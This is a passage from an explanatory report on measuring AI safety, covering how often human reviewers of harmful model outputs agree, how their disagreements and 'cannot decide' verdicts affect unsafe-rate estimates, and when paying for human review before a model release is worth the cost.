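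Automation therefore spared people some exposure, but two of the three candidate judges would have left many of the worst items for human review. The researchers avoided this by choosing GPT-5.6 Sol. Reviewers then checked samples of its verdicts in three languages and accepted more than 87% overall. An evaluator whose only permitted judge behaves like Fable 5 would have to either expose reviewers to most of the unsafe items or leave those items unscored.

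### How often do reviewers disagree?

Published agreement figures range from almost perfect to very poor, partly because the tasks differ. Zhou and colleagues had two people label a random sample of 185 responses to harmful requests. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, two people judged each of 216 simulated runs against a safety rule written for that case. Annotators in *Guarding with Judgment* chose whether to allow, warn, review or refuse. In *FUSE*, three experts in chemical and biological safety scored 50 dialogues and 50 single responses. Psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study rated 360 responses on eight five-point scales. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), graduate students read failed agent runs and identified the agent role and step that caused each failure.

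Reviewers agree on some items by chance. Two who each label 5% of items unsafe at random would agree on 90.5% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For graded scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between responses.

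| Study | Reviewers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Two annotators | 182 of 183 safe-or-unsafe labels (kappa 0.96) |
| *LPS-Bench* | Two annotators | 210 of 216 runs (97%) |
| *Guarding with Judgment* | Two annotators | 85.5% of labels |
| *FUSE* | Three safety experts | Kappa 0.71 for dialogues, 0.68 for responses |
| *LongRCA Bench* | Graduate students | 66% on the role, 40% on the exact step |
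| Jafari and colleagues | Three psychiatrists | ICC 0.09 to 0.30 |

The experts did not agree with each other more than the other reviewers did. But none of these studies gave both groups the same items, and the experts had harder tasks, so this doesn't show that expertise is useless. A lay reviewer can easily recognise a plain refusal, but two lay reviewers who both believe a false recipe would agree and be wrong. A clear rule and a simple choice seem to help reviewers agree more than credentials do. Borderline items make agreement harder. In *BabelSafe*, lay reviewers matched the dataset's labels 88.1% of the time on simple requests, but 72.6% of the time on responses written to fall near the limits of the policy.

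*AfriGuard* reports that all three native speakers gave the same safe-or-unsafe label on 98.8% of requests. But the researchers had asked language teams with low agreement to recheck their labels, so the figure overstates how often people would agree independently.

Jafari and colleagues' result is most worrying for severe items. On average, the psychiatrists' scores differed from their shared mean by about 0.60 points for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts or reinforcing hallucinations, compared with 0.46 for responses about attention disorders. This difference is modest, and a low ICC can partly reflect responses of similar quality. But the interviews showed that the psychiatrists disagreed because they applied different standards, not because they were careless. One gave high marks for setting boundaries only if the chatbot explicitly said it was an AI and not a professional,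 and gave 92% of responses a 2 out of 5. Another accepted a suggestion to seek professional help.

*Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) found good overall agreement on harm, but people disagreed noticeably about one model's most harmful responses. The evidence that disagreement rises with severity is therefore only suggestive, and it comes from very different kinds of harm.

### What disagreement does to the unsafe rate

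In the earlier random sample of 20 unscored responses, reviewers found 6 unsafe, which put the overall unsafe rate between 4.0% and 6.1%. Suppose instead that two reviewers agree that 5 are unsafe and 12 are safe, but disagree on the other 3. The sample then contains between 5 and 8 unsafe responses. Allowing for both the disagreements and sampling error, the overall rate is between 3.8% and 6.7%. Each disputed response moves the estimate by 0.3 percentage points.

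As with panels of judges, extra reviewers help most if their mistakes are independent. When reviewers apply different standards, the result of a vote depends on which reviewers the evaluator chooses. One of the three experts in *FUSE* rated the dialogues' safety at 51 out of 100 on average, while the other two averaged about 62 and 63. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), three of the researchers reviewed the responses themselves so that no outside worker would see the material. Of 76 responses that an automated judge had labelled unsafe, they individually overruled 7, 5 and 15.

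*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to describe their human graders' qualifications and how they recruited them. It warns that scores from only a few graders may be unreliable. Publishing how many items each reviewer marked unsafe, without names, would also show how much the result depends on one strict or lenient reviewer.

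### Why people need to be able to say "cannot decide"

A reviewer who can't tell whether a synthesis would work, but has to choose "safe" or "unsafe", will guess. The guess looks like any other verdict, so the results seem more certain than they are. A default answer causes a similar problem. One of *AfriGuard*'s prompts instructs AI classifiers to prefer "unsafe" when unsure. That is sensible for a filter, but in a measurement it counts uncertain items as unsafe.

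Several projects avoid this. Zhou and colleagues left two uncertain ratings out of their agreement figure instead of counting them as safe, and resolved them separately later. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, let annotators choose "ambiguous". In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), reviewers of phone-operating agents could flag an item for a third expert.

An item that reviewers cannot decide should remain in the count of unscored items. When *LPS-Bench* compared the automated judge with people, it excluded the six runs on which its annotators disagreed. Those runs were probably harder than average, so leaving them out may make the judge look slightly better. Reviewers could also overuse "cannot decide" to get through difficult material faster. Asking for a short reason discourages this and helps the evaluator choose the next step. If the reviewer lacks the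 expertise, another specialist may be able to decide, but if the grading rule is unclear, adding reviewers won't resolve the item.

### When is a review worth its cost?

A review can only improve a release decision if its result could change that decision. Before any human review, the first model's unsafe rate is between 3.1% and 9.1%. The model would therefore pass a 10% limit and fail a 3% limit regardless of how many of the 60 unscored responses are unsafe. With a 5% limit, the decision depends on the review, because the model passes only if no more than 19 of the 60 are unsafe.

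The sample of 20 would not settle whether the model passes, because its range of 4.0% to 6.1% includes the limit. Reviewing the other 40 costs another $2,000 in the illustrative budget. If the full review finds 18 unsafe responses, the rate is 4.9% and the model passes. Two more "unsafe" verdicts would make it fail, so the result could still depend on a disagreement between reviewers.

Suppose a wrong release would cost $10 million. A review that costs $3,800 is worth paying for if it has more than about a 1 in 2,600 chance of preventing that mistake. If the review also delays the release by two days at $1 million a day, the chance has to be above 20%. Delay can therefore cost far more than reviewers' pay, which is a good reason to recruit and train reviewers before the run. A developer that counts only its own losses will review too little, because much of the harm from a dangerous model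 would fall on other people.

Expert review doesn't guarantee a clear answer either. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus using one of two AI models, and an expert graded their plans. The developer used the trial as one input in assessing the risk of release. Because the sample was small and included an outlier, the developer concluded only that neither model gave novices material help.

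Some items should stay unscored, either because nobody with the right expertise may legally read them or because the result could not affect the decision and review would only expose more people to disturbing material. The evaluator should say so and publish the gap, as in the earlier report table. A developer could use secrecy or reviewers' welfare as an excuse to avoid finding bad results, which is another reason to count unscored items as unsafe when a model has to meet a release limit.
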